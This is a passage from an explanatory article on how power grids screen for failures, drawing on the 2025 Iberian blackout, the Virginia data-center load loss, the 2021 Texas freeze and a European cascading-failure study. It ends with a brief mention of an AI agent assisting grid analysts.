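Some evidence suggests that cost played a part, as we would expect from the margin argument. Daví-Arderius and Graf (2026), in *Iberian Peninsula Blackout*, describe the event as a trade-off between operational risk and consumer cost. European short-term markets first schedule power stations as if the network had no limits, and they give voltage control no value. The operator then has to correct the schedule and add voltage control, often by paying for power stations that the market left out. The low number of voltage-controlling units fits this explanation but doesn't show that cost caused the blackout, since the units that did run also controlled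 the voltage less well than expected.

### An unforeseeable path and a visible mechanism

Albustami and Taha say the exact path of the blackout was very hard to predict because it combined two oscillations, the operators' countermeasures, a fall in renewable output and the behavior of individual relays. But the mechanism was visible before the collapse in the small voltage margins, fixed power factors, manual reactors and poorly monitored generators.

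According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants before the event and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements. This is evidence that the mechanism was visible without hindsight. UKERC calls the conditions challenging but says they "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

Albustami and Taha propose a way to screen for the mechanism during operation. For each event in a library, such as the loss of a plant or the disconnection of a large load, their software does the following:

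1. It estimates how the voltage at every plant's overvoltage relay will change over the next second or two.
2. It divides the largest rise by the relay's margin, and flags the event if the result is 1 or more.
3. It predicts which plants would disconnect next, once the first trip has removed their neighbors' absorption.
4. If there is time, it looks for the cheapest fast adjustment of reactive power that prevents the trips.

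Engineers express these voltages as multiples of the normal level. If a relay disconnects its plant at 1.10 and the voltage is now 1.09, the margin is 0.01. An event that raises the voltage by 0.011 uses 110% of that margin, so the software flags it.

The library contained 185 events on four standard test grids. Detailed simulation showed that 55 of them caused further trips. The method flagged all 55 and raised five false alarms. It certified 122 events as safe, and none of these caused a trip within the period the method covers.

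The larger test used a model with 2,000 connection points and conditions similar to those in Spain. The most exposed plant started just 0.01 below its trip level. Albustami and Taha then reduced renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, as on 28 April. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds and 14 more followed within two seconds. The area split from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first trip. They also changed one condition at a time:

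| Change to the model | Plant output lost before the split | Time of the split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,209 MW | 19 seconds |
| No reduction in renewable output | 0 | No split |
| Renewable plants adjust to the voltage | 0 | No split |
| Absorption continues after a plant trips | 1,782 MW | 55 seconds |
| Starting margin of 0.02 | 2,597 MW | 33 seconds |
| Starting margin of 0.03 | 1,036 MW | 59 seconds |
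| Starting margin of 0.04 | 310 MW | 82 seconds |

A larger starting margin delayed the split but did not prevent it, because a growing oscillation eventually separated the area. The delay could still leave time to switch a reactor by hand, for which Albustami and Taha allow 30 seconds. With a margin of 0.03, the first plant tripped after 42 seconds. Letting the renewable plants respond to the voltage helped more than any of these margins.

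Albustami and Taha also screened the model grid as it stood before the fall in output. The method flagged that fall and 45 of the other 73 events in the library, including all 33 that caused further trips in simulation. Those 33 included the individual loss of 20 of the model's 26 renewable plants. The simulated grid therefore failed the N-1 test badly once the test included the plants' own relays. This doesn't prove that the Spanish grid was equally fragile, since they chose the starting margins themselves.

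They acknowledge that their method screens only the events in its library, as existing contingency software does. It also needs accurate data from inside the plants. With only measurements from the transmission network, it had too little information to assess 98% of the plants. With an uncertainty of 0.01 in the relay settings, it could certify only one event across the three larger test grids.

On 28 April, many relay settings differed from the requirements. Software that relied on the official settings could have certified plants that were about to disconnect. Albustami and Taha have tested the method only against simulations of the same model grids, not against measurements from a real grid.

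### Virginia and Texas

An unlisted event doesn't always cause a blackout. The loss of about 1,500 MW of data-center load in Virginia in July 2024 was not on the operators' lists, and the grid kept running. NERC's incident review traced the loss to a single faulty line that short-circuited six times in under 90 seconds as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it. Some data centers counted the voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switched to back-up power and stayed on it.

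The N-1 list included a fault on this line, but not customers' response to several faults in a row. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators disconnected voltage-supporting equipment to bring the voltage down. The buffers they held for other purposes were enough, as the carry-over condition requires. It probably helped that Virginia belongs to a grid covering most of eastern North America, on which 1,500 MW is a small disturbance.

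After its review, NERC issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended changes in how grid companies study and connect large loads. The transfer of about 3,800 MW still happened in July 2026. Adding an event to a list prepares the operator for it, but customers' equipment can still cause it.

In February 2021, Texas had the right kind of buffer but far too little of it. A long freeze raised demand for heating, disabled power stations and cut natural gas supplies to others. A joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator FERC found that generation outages averaged about 34,000 MW for more than two days. That is roughly 25 times the output of the state's largest generating unit. At the worst point, the grid operator disconnected about 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power.

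The outages had a common cause, so the Texas crisis is a clear case of joint movement, kind (b). Suppose a grid has 100 equal power stations, each with a 5% chance of being out of service. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing 30 or more at once is below one in a quadrillion. The Texas failures also reinforced each other, because the emergency cuts removed power from some of the facilities that supplied gas to power stations.

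Load shedding nevertheless saved the Texas grid from total collapse. The grid was short of generation, so disconnecting customers relieved the problem, which it could not do in Spain.

### Adding to the list after an incident

Contingency lists grow mostly in response to accidents. The panel on the Iberian blackout made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the blackout's root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They include automatic control of reactors, checks on relay settings, and defense plans that respond to fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone adopts them.

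Learning from failures this way is slow, and lessons from one country often aren't applied in another. After an earlier freeze in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting power stations better against cold weather, but this did not become a general requirement before 2021. UKERC notes that a British power cut in August 2019 had already shown the need to check whether power stations deliver the services they promise. Spain had a similar weakness six years later.

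An investigation can also lead planners to prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last event. Power Magazine reports that the root causes in Spain closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. Still, the panel had to amend two recommendations from the investigation of that incident to cover fast overvoltage. A separate ENTSO-E inquiry has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News, so the mechanism is not unique to Spain.

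### Searching for failures in advance

The alternative is to look for dangerous events before they happen. Much of the harm comes after the first failure. EE Power's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid* describes an earlier study of European blackouts in which cascading events accounted for 91% of the power lost. Severe weather caused 32% of those cascades.

The largest recent search is by Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*. They modeled the continental grid at several levels of carbon emissions, from close to today's down to zero. For every three-hour period of a year, they calculated a dispatch that satisfies the N-1 rule, then removed every pair of lines except those whose loss would trivially cut the network in two. This produced about 1.1 billion double failures for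 each emissions level.

After each double failure, their software recalculated the flows and removed any overloaded lines, repeating this until the grid either stabilized or split into pieces. A piece that exports power has too much generation after a split, and one that imports has too little. Its frequency then changes at a rate of

50 × Δ*P* / (2*E*) hertz per second,

where Δ*P* is the imbalance in gigawatts and *E* is the inertia in gigawatt-seconds (GWs). Titz and colleagues assume a complete blackout in that piece if the rate exceeds 1. With an imbalance of 10 gigawatts, a piece with 400 GWs of inertia changes by about 0.6 hertz per second and survives. A piece with 200 GWs changes by 1.25 and goes dark.

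If the network stays as it is, splits that cut off at least 80% of demand become roughly 100 times as frequent in a zero-emissions system as in today's. Solar and wind power travel longer distances, which loads the lines more heavily, and they replace generators that supply inertia. The search behind these frequencies starts after two lines have failed and gives every pair equal weight, so it shows where the grid is fragile but doesn't estimate how likely a blackout is in a given year.

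Protection looks cheap by comparison. Titz and colleagues calculate that either adding inertia, for about €1.1 billion a year, or reinforcing selected lines, for less than €2.5 billion a year, would bring the risk at zero emissions back to today's level. *Joule* published the study in December 2026. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) puts the cost at about 2% of current spending on Europe's electricity system.

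Reinforcements protect against double failures only if the grid doesn't use the added capacity to import more power. Suppose the town that imports power over two lines builds a third, also with a limit of 100 MW. The N-1 rule now allows imports of up to 200 MW, so the cheapest dispatch imports all 150 MW. If two lines then fail, the third trips because it can't carry 150 MW, and the whole town loses power. With only two lines and the N-1 rule, the town would still have had 50 MW from the local station after a double failure. If the town builds the third line but keeps imports at 100 MW, it can survive any double failure without losing any supply.

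Holding back the third line costs the town €1,500 an hour in more expensive local power, and the N-1 rule doesn't require it, so the margin argument applies. Titz and colleagues therefore assume the market can't use the added capacity. They note that current regulation generally favors using all available transmission capacity, so reserving some would change how Europe runs its grid.

Despite its size, the search could not have found the Iberian blackout because its equations, like those in the dispatch example, leave out voltage and reactive power. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, raised this limitation in comments to SMC España. Buying extra inertia might even be a poor way to guard against a similar event, since the panel found that it would not have kept the peninsula synchronized. Some machines that supply inertia also support voltage, but a planner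 whose model omits voltage has no reason to prefer them.

Artificial intelligence could make such searches faster and broader. Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future* describes a pilot, started with three German grid operators in February 2026, in which an AI agent carries out the usual steps of grid analysis and leaves the decision to staff. This should save time, but speed alone won't reveal a failure that the analysis leaves out. To find one, an agent would have to check the model itself, for example by comparing its relay settings with records of how plants have behaved.

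Operators can already do some of this without AI, because the real grid responds in ways that no model includes. The panel recommended that they investigate every unexpected generator trip, even if it causes no trouble. EPRI found that overvoltage relays had frequently disconnected generators in Spain before the blackout. An operator who learns why one solar plant disconnected may discover a wrong setting that dozens of other plants share.
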